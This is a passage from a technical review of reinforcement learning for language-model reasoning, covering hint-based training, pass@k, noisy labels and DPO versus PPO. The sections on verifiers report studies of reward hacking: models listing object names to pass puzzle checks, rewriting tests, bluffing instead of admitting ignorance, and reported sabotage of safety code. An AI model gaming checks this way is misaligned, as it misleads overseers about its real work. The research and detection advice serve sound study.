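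A third approach is to train on pass@k instead of the average reward. In the version the team tested, each correct rollout in a group of n gets a reward of k/n. A wrong one gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 randomly chosen other rollouts include a correct one. With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 4, that chance is 3/7, so a wrong answer gets 43 per cent of the correct one's reward. At k = 8 the two rewards are equal, so the group gives no signal. If no rollout is correct, every reward is zero for any k. In the experiments, increasing k lowered both the average reward and the number of hard problems solved.

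### Easy problems that hold back hard ones

Qu and colleagues tested whether skills learned on easy problems carry over to harder ones by adding 256 problems that the starting model solved about 30 per cent of the time. Pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than with training on the hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. Adding problems with a pass rate of about 60 per cent instead was worse still.

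The team attributes this to ray interference, a term from a 2019 paper on deep reinforcement learning by Schaul, Borsa and colleagues. The policy generates its own training data, so problems that already earn reward supply most of the gradient. Because all problems share the same weights, updates that improve the easy ones can stall or reverse progress on the hard ones. Without division by the standard deviation, a prompt's influence is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.3 therefore has about 42 times the influence of one with a pass rate of 0.005.

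A smaller experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model usually received no reward until it solved the problem by chance, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of adding a closely related easy problem. The text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes many more training steps.

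Interference may not explain the whole loss in the larger experiment, because the easy problems also used some of the fixed number of updates, leaving fewer for the hard ones. This would slow progress but would not alone explain why it stopped.

### Guiding rollouts with part of a solution

POPE stands for "privileged on-policy exploration", where privileged information is information that the model has in training but not in use. The method has four steps:

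1. Take a human-written solution to each hard problem and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the starting model reaches at least one correct answer. If none works, use a random opening shorter than about a quarter of the solution.
3. Write a second version of the prompt, containing the problem, the opening and an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
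4. Run GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts.

The model is trained only on its own continuations, not on the opening. One problem is to find the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions built from positive numbers arranged in a circle. Its opening contains a definition of the sum, a note that the bound is the sum's largest possible value, and a suggestion to try successive powers of a small number.

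Qu and colleagues give this explanation for why training on guided prompts also helps on unguided ones. A guided rollout starts at a point where the model can sometimes finish the problem, so training makes it better at finishing from there. On the unguided prompt, the model then only has to reach a similar point. Models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so guided rollouts also include steps near the start of the problem, which an unguided rollout can reach.

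To test this, the team changed the instruction to forbid repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the opening. The model then solved more of the guided problems, but its pass@32 on the unguided versions was lower. This fits the explanation and suggests that when a rollout restates the opening, training reinforces the restated steps along with the rest of the answer. On the circle problem, the model trained with the original instruction tried making later numbers much smaller than earlier ones, without any hint. The model trained with the changed instruction set all the numbers equal and reached only a crude bound.

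### What guidance added

The table gives percentages. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| The same, with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
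| The same, with guidance | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, with guidance | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| SFT on the human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on openings with the model's own correct continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The AIME gain reported in the paper's summary, from 48 to 58 per cent, comes from guided training with 256 easy problems. The same mixture without guidance reached 57.2 per cent, so guidance accounts for only 1.6 of the 10.6 points. With 1,000 easy problems, guidance added 0.1 points. Its effect is clearer on HMMT, the harder competition, where it raised pass@16 from 60.1 to 70.4 in the 1,000-problem mixture.

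Guidance made the largest difference on the hard set, but the model was trained on those problems, so part of the improvement may come from learning particular answers. Adding guided versions to the 1,000-problem mixture also increased the share of prompts about hard problems from a fifth to a third. The hard problems were selected because the model had always failed them, yet plain GRPO raised pass@1 on them from 0.6 to 13.6 per cent without guidance, so it is an essential control.

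Both SFT runs did worse than plain GRPO on the hard set and worse than the untrained model on AIME. The human solutions differ greatly in style from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them disrupted that reasoning. Starting reinforcement learning from an SFT model did not help either, because its rollouts had become too similar to one another to include rare successes.

### Other ways to supply hints

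POPE chooses each hint once and keeps it for the whole run. Other methods change the source of the hint, its length, or the prompt the update applies to. Liao and colleagues have the policy write its own hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write them. *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the length of the hint to each prompt's difficulty. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) samples with a hint but computes the update for the original prompt. All four still need a reference solution to each problem.

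| Hint | Model | Average with GRPO | Average with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the policy | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| Written by a trained model | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Adaptive length | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Update for the original prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.8 | 31.7 |

Only the first two methods share benchmarks and training prompts. Their reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, which inflates the scores and makes gaps of one or two points hard to interpret.

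**Hints from the policy.** The policy reads the reference solution and writes a short plan as a hint. Training starts without hints, then tries up to three increasingly informative levels of hint while every rollout fails. This assumes that the policy can summarise a solution it could not find. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the method depends on outside help. Hints work better if the policy keeps rewriting them as it improves. On 4,500 very hard prompts, fresh hints gave a score 2.0 points higher than ten prepared hints per prompt did. The method takes 2.3 times as long as GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. A faster version sets the hint level from the previous epoch's results and takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO, but its gains over GRPO are only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

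**A trained hint writer.** A hint can produce correct rollouts by giving the solution away, and such rollouts may do little for the original prompt. Xia and colleagues measure this with hint reliance, the log-probability of a correct rollout with the hint minus its log-probability without it. If ρ is the average reliance of the correct rollouts, p_h the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it, they prove that

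$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

When half of the hinted rollouts are correct and the average reliance is 3, the unhinted pass rate is at least 2.5 per cent. The hint writer receives the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution, and generates four hints. Its reward is the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as reliance grows. Removing that factor lowered the final averages from 24.6 to 23.7 for the Llama model and from 44.2 to 42.7 for the Qwen model.

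In practice, the reward uses reliance per token, which makes the guarantee very weak. A reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which reduces the lower bound in the example to about 0.002 per cent. The hint writer can also get around the ban on revealing answers. One of the paper's examples of a good conceptual hint, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, mentions a result "just above 25", when the correct answer is 25. Each training step takes 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with GRPO, and the increase is largest for the weaker model, which needs the most hints.

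**Adaptive length.** Zhang and colleagues give the policy the opening of a stronger model's solution, and make the opening longer for prompts the policy fails more often. If the maximum is 20 per cent of the solution, a prompt that the policy solves in two of eight attempts gets about the first 15 per cent. Higher maximums gave worse results in their tests on vision-language models.

They also show why hinted and unhinted rollouts should not share a group without a correction. Suppose two of eight unhinted rollouts and six of eight hinted ones are correct. Hinted rollouts then get most of the positive advantages, and unhinted rollouts get most of the negative ones. In a run with shared groups, the reward on hinted prompts kept rising while the reward on unhinted prompts collapsed. In the example above, their correction doubles the advantage of a correct unhinted rollout and halves that of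 a wrong one. For hinted rollouts, it multiplies the advantage by 0.67 if the rollout is correct and by 1.5 if it is wrong.

On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the four earlier hint methods that the team tested had average scores between 25.6 and 51.8, all below plain GRPO's 56.5. Some of those runs crashed, so the team scored their last usable checkpoints. The solutions were also about 3,100 tokens long, while the methods were designed for solutions of a few hundred tokens.

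### Sampling with a hint and scoring without one

Training on hinted prompts maximises the pass rate with hints, but users need the model to solve problems without them. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which these goals conflict. A shortcut always works when the hint is present and never works otherwise, while sound reasoning sometimes works with or without the hint. Training only on the hinted prompt favours the shortcut. POPE is partly protected because half its prompts are unguided, and the shortcut earns no reward on those.

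Their method samples from the hinted prompt g(x) but computes the update for the original prompt x, multiplying each token's advantage by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x), y_{<t})}$$

and applying the usual clipping. A token that was likely only because of the hint gets a small weight. For whole answers, before any update, the average weight is p/q for correct rollouts and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones, where p is the pass rate without the hint and q the pass rate with it. If the hint raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5, correct rollouts get an average weight of 0.02 and wrong ones 1.98.

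This is a problem for prompts that the model never solves, because an exact correction gives the same average update as sampling without the hint, and that update is close to zero when p is. Agrawal and colleagues point out that wrong rollouts still contribute, but when nearly all unhinted answers are wrong, the average gradient over wrong answers is also close to zero. An exact correction can therefore reduce noise, because successes with small weights appear in many groups, but it cannot add a direction of improvement that unhinted sampling lacks. The implementation weights and clips each token separately, so its correction is not exact, and part of its gain may come from this inexactness.

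The method still did well in tests. Training with it on 595 problems that Qwen2.5 7B had failed 64 times each gave an average of 31.7 on three other benchmarks, compared with 30.3 for the team's version of POPE and 27.8 for GRPO. About two thirds of the lead over POPE comes from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, where results varied by about two points between seeds. The paper also states that guided methods without the correction fall below GRPO on smaller models. Its tables show this for two such methods, but POPE stayed slightly ahead of GRPO at both smaller sizes, with one seed each.

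Leaving out the correction is risky. When Agrawal and colleagues sampled with a hint and scored the answer as if it came from the original prompt, the reward collapsed. In a similar test by Liao and colleagues, the average fell from 59.2 to 56.5. Code that adds hints should either compute probabilities with the hint in the prompt or apply the correction.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

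Hints help a policy that almost never finds a correct answer by itself. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning without hints can give a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning does not give models new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing both increasing numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with many. They concluded that training concentrates probability on some of the solutions the base model could already produce, and that the trained model loses others.

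Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 0.05 on each of ten problems, and training raises the rate to 0.9 on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 54 per cent, while pass@100 falls from 99 to 60 per cent.

The replies dispute different parts of the argument. *ProRL* (2025), which trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, reports solving problems that the base model failed on every attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a base model given many attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage at large k. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*,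 Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately.

### Controlled studies from 2026

It is hard to know what an ordinary model has seen in pretraining. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reduced this uncertainty by using an artificial arithmetic task in which made-up symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around after 10. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards, and others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

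The team taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model one or both strategies through SFT on problems of two to five steps. They then ran GRPO and tested the models on problems of six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught in SFT | After SFT | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

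After SFT on both strategies, the model chose between them at random. During GRPO, it learned to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 steps, and its calculations kept improving after that. Models that had learned only one strategy never found the other. The backward-only model improved from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on long problems that required finding the starting number, but stayed at about 12 per cent on those that required finding the result. Training on problems no longer than those in the SFT data did not improve either strategy.

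In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several problems together. When the SFT data included chains of two, GRPO extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the SFT data included no chains, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a small model, up to 1,000 updates and a KL penalty, so longer or less constrained training might still have found new strategies.

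Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, instead varied how often a model produced a target behaviour before training. The target was a film quotation, and the reward was 1 if the answer contained it and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. Qwen2 7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time before training, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it. Qwen3 1.7B, which produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time, never learned it. About one in 200 of its rollouts would succeed, so sampling more rollouts might have been enough for it to learn.

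Clay and colleagues also tested rewards that give partial credit. For the quotation, the reward depended on how many edits would turn the answer into the target. For a competition problem, a judge model gave credit for each of five intermediate results. They conclude that an accurate reward of this kind can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. However, such a reward also supplies a lot of information about the solution. Measuring the distance to a known sentence is close to telling the model what to write, and few real problems come with a reliable list of intermediate results.

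Together, the two studies suggest that which problems a model can learn to solve depends on the reward and the earlier training. Rewarding only final answers can extend a strategy to longer problems, but only if some attempts succeed. Hints, demonstrations and partial credit supply information that the policy's own attempts do not.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

Comparing pass@k at small and large k is a good way to tell whether training has made a model more reliable but less varied. When a verifier can pick out the correct attempt, pass@k is also the share of problems the model can solve in practice with k attempts.

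Failing every one of a limited number of attempts does not establish that a problem is beyond a model. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 has a 3 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts, 23 per cent in 256 and 64 per cent in 1,024. When a model samples from its full distribution, every finite answer has some probability, so even a very weak model would eventually solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Any boundary between what a model can and cannot do therefore depends on the number of attempts chosen.

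Guessing also becomes more effective as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a pass rate of 0.001 and would solve about 23 per cent of the problems with 256 attempts at each. Proofs and working programs are much harder to guess.

If training makes ten problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, pass@k averaged over all problems may not change. Evaluators should therefore compare the models problem by problem and read the successful answers to problems that only one model solves. They should also tune the sampling temperature for each model, because reinforcement learning often makes rollouts less varied at the same temperature.

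Part of the dispute is about definitions. If training raises a pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5, the base model could already produce the answer, and pass@k at a very large k will barely change. But someone who asks once will now get a correct answer half the time instead of almost never.

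## When hard prompts reward the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning on hard prompts relies on rare successes, so a verifier that misjudges even a few answers can badly distort training. On an easy prompt, correct answers far outnumber the wrong ones that the verifier accepts, but on a hard prompt, an accepted wrong answer may be the only rewarded rollout in its group. In a group of eight, GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a lone correct solution.

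### Why difficulty raises the risk

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones, a larger share of the reward goes to wrong answers as the true pass rate falls.

| True pass rate | Share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 66% |
| 0.001 | 95% |

Selecting prompts by difficulty makes this problem worse. With this verifier, a prompt that the model can never solve has an apparent pass rate of 0.02 and a 15 per cent chance of at least one accepted answer in eight rollouts. If an answer is accepted, a filter that keeps prompts with a low but non-zero pass rate will keep the prompt.

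### Wrong reference answers collect among the hard prompts

An easy problem with a wrong reference answer looks hard, because the verifier rejects the correct solution. Suppose 200 prompts in a pool of 10,000 (2 per cent) have wrong reference answers. If a developer selects the 1,000 prompts that appear hardest and all 200 are among them, 20 per cent of the selected prompts have wrong reference answers.

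*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong labels into inactive ones, which the model's rollouts never match, and active ones, which they can match. Inactive labels only waste rollouts, but active ones reward the model for a particular mistake. Keeping only prompts where at least one rollout matches the label removes the inactive labels and leaves the active ones in the training set.

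Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels matter. Some earlier studies found that models improved almost as much with entirely wrong labels as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind one of these results and found that 8 of 20 sampled "wrong" labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to match the same answer in a different form. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these was 9 per cent less accurate on the MATH-500 benchmark than when trained on clean labels, and no more accurate than when rewarded for any answer in the right format.

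The loss was 1.5 per cent when a tenth of the labels were wrong, and it grew as that share rose. When half were wrong, neither Dr. GRPO nor DAPO's dynamic sampling did noticeably better than plain GRPO.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. With up to 30 per cent wrong labels, test scores stayed close to those from clean training in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. The two findings are compatible at low error rates, since a loss of 1.5 per cent is also close to clean training. But the mislabelled problems in the second experiment were chosen at random, so it does not show what happens when errors are concentrated among the hardest prompts.

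Real datasets can have error rates well above 2 per cent. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Shortcuts on logic puzzles

A verifier can also check too little even when it has the right reference answer. Models then learn reward hacking, earning reward without doing the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

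A simple verifier checks only whether the rule labels those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the team retested each answer after renaming all the trains and cars, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. The table shows the number of these shortcuts in each tier of 250 puzzles.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
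| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Across all models tested, about 460 of 500 shortcuts came from the medium and hard tiers. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the total, but the other models showed the same pattern, with 128 shortcuts in the two harder tiers and 4 in the two easier ones. Models also took more shortcuts with more reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort and 32 at medium effort, although it solved more of the hard puzzles properly as effort increased.

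Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in eight models that they believe were not trained using reinforcement learning with a verifier. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, so the comparison between the two Olmo models is more informative. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, and Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13, which is still a small number to base a conclusion on.

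A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The team took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model after DPO and ran reinforcement learning on the puzzles twice, changing only the verifier. With the simple verifier, the scores before and after renaming began to diverge at around step 250 and differed by about 3.5 points by step 500, out of a maximum reward of 10. With the renaming check as the verifier, the two scores did not diverge at any point in the run.

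### How hacking starts and spreads

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked at the stage before reinforcement learning. In its task, a model must find a calculation that uses some given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the test passes, which it can achieve by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers separately measured whether the model had really solved the puzzle, and did not use this measure in training.

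Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with GRPO. The next experiment began with SFT on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes used when it could not find a solution. The models still almost never hacked after SFT, but reinforcement learning then made hacking more frequent in some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, eventually hacked on 96 per cent of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

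The behaviour carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a monitor model flagged solutions as hacks if they copied answers from the visible tests or otherwise avoided solving the problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were only 10 and 14 per cent.

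This is the opposite of the pattern in the train puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that hacks are harder on difficult problems. This is not fully convincing, because returning the expected outputs for three visible tests takes little skill on any problem. The hacking rate also counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, and honest passes are rarer on hard problems, which should raise the rate.

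Other evidence suggests that difficulty alone is a poor predictor of reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer questions about images, using a reward that favoured refusing. Adding ambiguous cases raised the hacking rate from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent for a 2-billion-parameter model. They attribute this more to the reward, which is least accurate near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, than to difficulty itself. Hard prompts are most dangerous when the verifier also makes errors that the model can exploit.

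Removing the hacks from the SFT data worked best in Countdown-Code. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and real success reached about 78 per cent. Reducing the reward for detected hacks also allowed honest performance to recover. A strict warning in the prompt stopped the hacking but reduced real success to zero.

On hard prompts, such a penalty can fail if it is too small. If a hack still earns 0.25 after the penalty and the other seven rollouts in the group earn 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of +2.65. A partial penalty therefore has no effect unless the group also contains an honest success. Giving detected hacks no more reward than a failed attempt avoids this.

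Some alignment researchers see reward hacking as a step towards wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks later sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users. Khalifa and colleagues caution that a model needs only a loophole to hack its reward, not a hidden goal, and that their experiments do not show whether hacking leads to deliberate deception.

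### Whether training amplifies hacking or inherits it

Countdown-Code shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a rare habit, but other studies found that trained models mostly repeat errors their starting models already made. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty supports the latter finding. It implies that if the verifier accepts both a hack and a correct answer, the ratio of their probabilities should not change.

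In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested why real training departs from this, using a tiny transformer, 64 multiplication problems and a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors fixed. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8 per cent of the rewarded probability, averaged over problems. After training, their share was 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16 per cent when all problems shared one.

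The difference arises because all the prompts update the same weights. Accepting a wrong answer on one prompt makes that answer more likely on every prompt, while rejecting it makes it less likely. In an experiment where each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

They also derived a rough threshold for when training on other prompts reinforces a wrong answer. This tends to happen when the weighted share of prompts on which the answer is accepted exceeds the average pass rate. Each prompt's weight depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on that prompt affects the others. An error accepted on a tenth of prompts tends to die out when the average pass rate is 0.5, but tends to spread in a pool of hard prompts where the average is 0.05. The threshold leaves out other effects of similar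 size, so it indicates only a direction.

This could explain some of the disagreement. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown puzzle, whereas gaps in ordinary test suites usually differ from problem to problem. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a full-sized language model. Even in their small model, the results depended on the learning rate. At a higher rate, an error shared by all the problems came to account for most of the reward.

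### Answering questions that have no answer

Rewards for correct answers can also teach a model to stop admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. On a hard prompt, even guessing that is right once in a hundred attempts will sometimes get a large advantage, while "I don't know" never does.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect by training four models on competition mathematics with PPO. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

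They then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training | Ordinary problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declines unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
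| Accuracy on AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

The repair works but lowers accuracy. Some of the loss may come from bad labels, because a manual check found that about 13 per cent of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable. The 99 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the evaluation included no answerable factual questions, so it could not show whether the model now declined those too. Results also varied between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model barely changed with 10 per cent unanswerable problems and needed 30 per cent.

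Later work broadly supports the finding. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In Tulu 3, SFT and DPO mostly increased the share of these questions that the model declined, and the reinforcement learning stage with checked rewards reduced it. The paper's best-known figure, an average drop of 24 per cent in abstention among reasoning models, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because it comes from two models whose developers had fine-tuned them on written reasoning.

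Those models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) suggests that they still recognise their uncertainty and only their final behaviour needs to change. The method trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself with instructions to abstain. Training on one unanswerable question made the model override its doubts about a tenth as often.

Another approach is to change the reward. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for explaining what information is missing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives partial credit for "I don't know" and finds that a moderate amount of credit reduces invented answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

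The right amount depends on the pass rate. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analyse a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With pass rate p, answering earns more on average than declining if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a pass rate of 0.7, a model gains by answering as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2.3. At a pass rate of 0.05, a penalty of 0.053 cancels the gain. A penalty that suits ordinary prompts can therefore teach a model to stop attempting hard ones before it has had a chance to improve. In a test on school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a starting pass rate of 0.7 kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it learned to claim ignorance almost every time. It kept answering slightly above the predicted limit probably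 because its accuracy improved during training.

Bottman and Oblomkov found the same trade-off when a model could earn the easy reward by bluffing. One task asked whether a program was correct. The model earned a fixed reward for saying yes, even if the program had a bug, or a larger one for saying no and giving an input that exposed the bug. If the model finds such inputs too rarely for the larger reward to make up the difference, training favours saying yes. But when the larger reward was set too high, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

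Training first with a generous reward for valid attempts can help. On a logic task with a similar reward, the share of honest verdicts in three runs without this earlier training fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 per cent. In three runs that started from a model with the earlier training, the share never fell below 67 per cent. In an easier version of the task, the internal activations of models that had learned to bluff still differed between true and false statements, so the models had changed what they reported more than what they could recognise.

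### Checks before and during a run

1. **Audit the prompts with no passes.** Look for wrong reference answers, several valid answers and correct answers in an unexpected form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers, compared them using a symbolic checker and a judge model, and then read 100 examples by hand. This check misses wrong labels that the model sometimes matches, so include prompts with one or two passes. The list also depends on how a developer combines repeated measurements. For the same candidate prompts, Chakma and colleagues got 74 hard prompts with one rule and 228 with another.

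2. **Test the verifier with wrong answers.** Try empty answers, lists of the given examples, programs that return the expected test outputs, and the model's own common mistakes. If the verifier rejects all of 100 wrong answers, its true error rate could still be 3 per cent. At a pass rate of 0.01, that would make three quarters of the rewarded rollouts wrong. Fix errors that recur across prompts first. In the multiplication experiment, removing the shared error gave up to 38 points higher accuracy than removing the same number of scattered ones. This check misses tricks that nobody thought to try.

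3. **Keep a hidden second verifier.** Score some rollouts with a stricter check that never affects training, such as renamed objects or hidden tests, and watch the gap between the two scores. For coding tasks, also compare the test files before and after each rollout. The second verifier misses any mistake it shares with the first. It also becomes less useful if developers repeatedly choose checkpoints by its score.

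4. **Read high-reward rollouts.** Start with the only success in a group and with prompts where the new model earns more reward than the SFT model. Yao and colleagues found that hacks were especially common among the latter in several of their runs. Reading misses rare hacks and well-disguised ones. GPT-5, for example, hid a list of car names inside what looked like a general rule. A monitor model can read more rollouts, but the one in Countdown-Code agreed only moderately to substantially with human readers.

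5. **Watch held-out scores.** Include other kinds of task, unanswerable questions and similar answerable ones, and grade them with something other than the training verifier. Otherwise a hack can raise the held-out score too. In the multiplication experiment, the verifier's own score stayed above 97 per cent even in the runs where true accuracy was much lower. Held-out scores also react late, and an average can hide a hack that affects only a few hard prompts.

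## Choosing between DPO, reward-model RLHF and checked rewards

The choice depends first on what feedback a developer has, but DPO and reinforcement learning can each use either preferences or program checks.

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change two things at once. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO gets its scores from a separate reward model and trains on rollouts from the current policy. When later experiments trained DPO on fresh answers from the current policy, most of its disadvantage disappeared.

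### Models in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Training with the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, a more precise copy of them, the gradients and two running averages. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter. For a network with 8 billion parameters, that is about 128 gigabytes in training and 16 when frozen. The table assumes that every network is this size and leaves out the working memory needed to process text.

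| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Copy of the policy for generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | No | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | No | 128 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value function | Reference model, reward model | Yes | 304 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Yes | 176 GB |
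| GRPO with a program as verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | Yes | 144 GB |

With the same reward model, PPO needs more memory than GRPO only because it also uses a value function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most open-source training frameworks now use GRPO by default. When a program checks the answers, GRPO holds no more weights in memory than DPO, but using a large judge model to grade some of the answers adds to the total. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter judge, for example, would add about 64 gigabytes.

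### Compute

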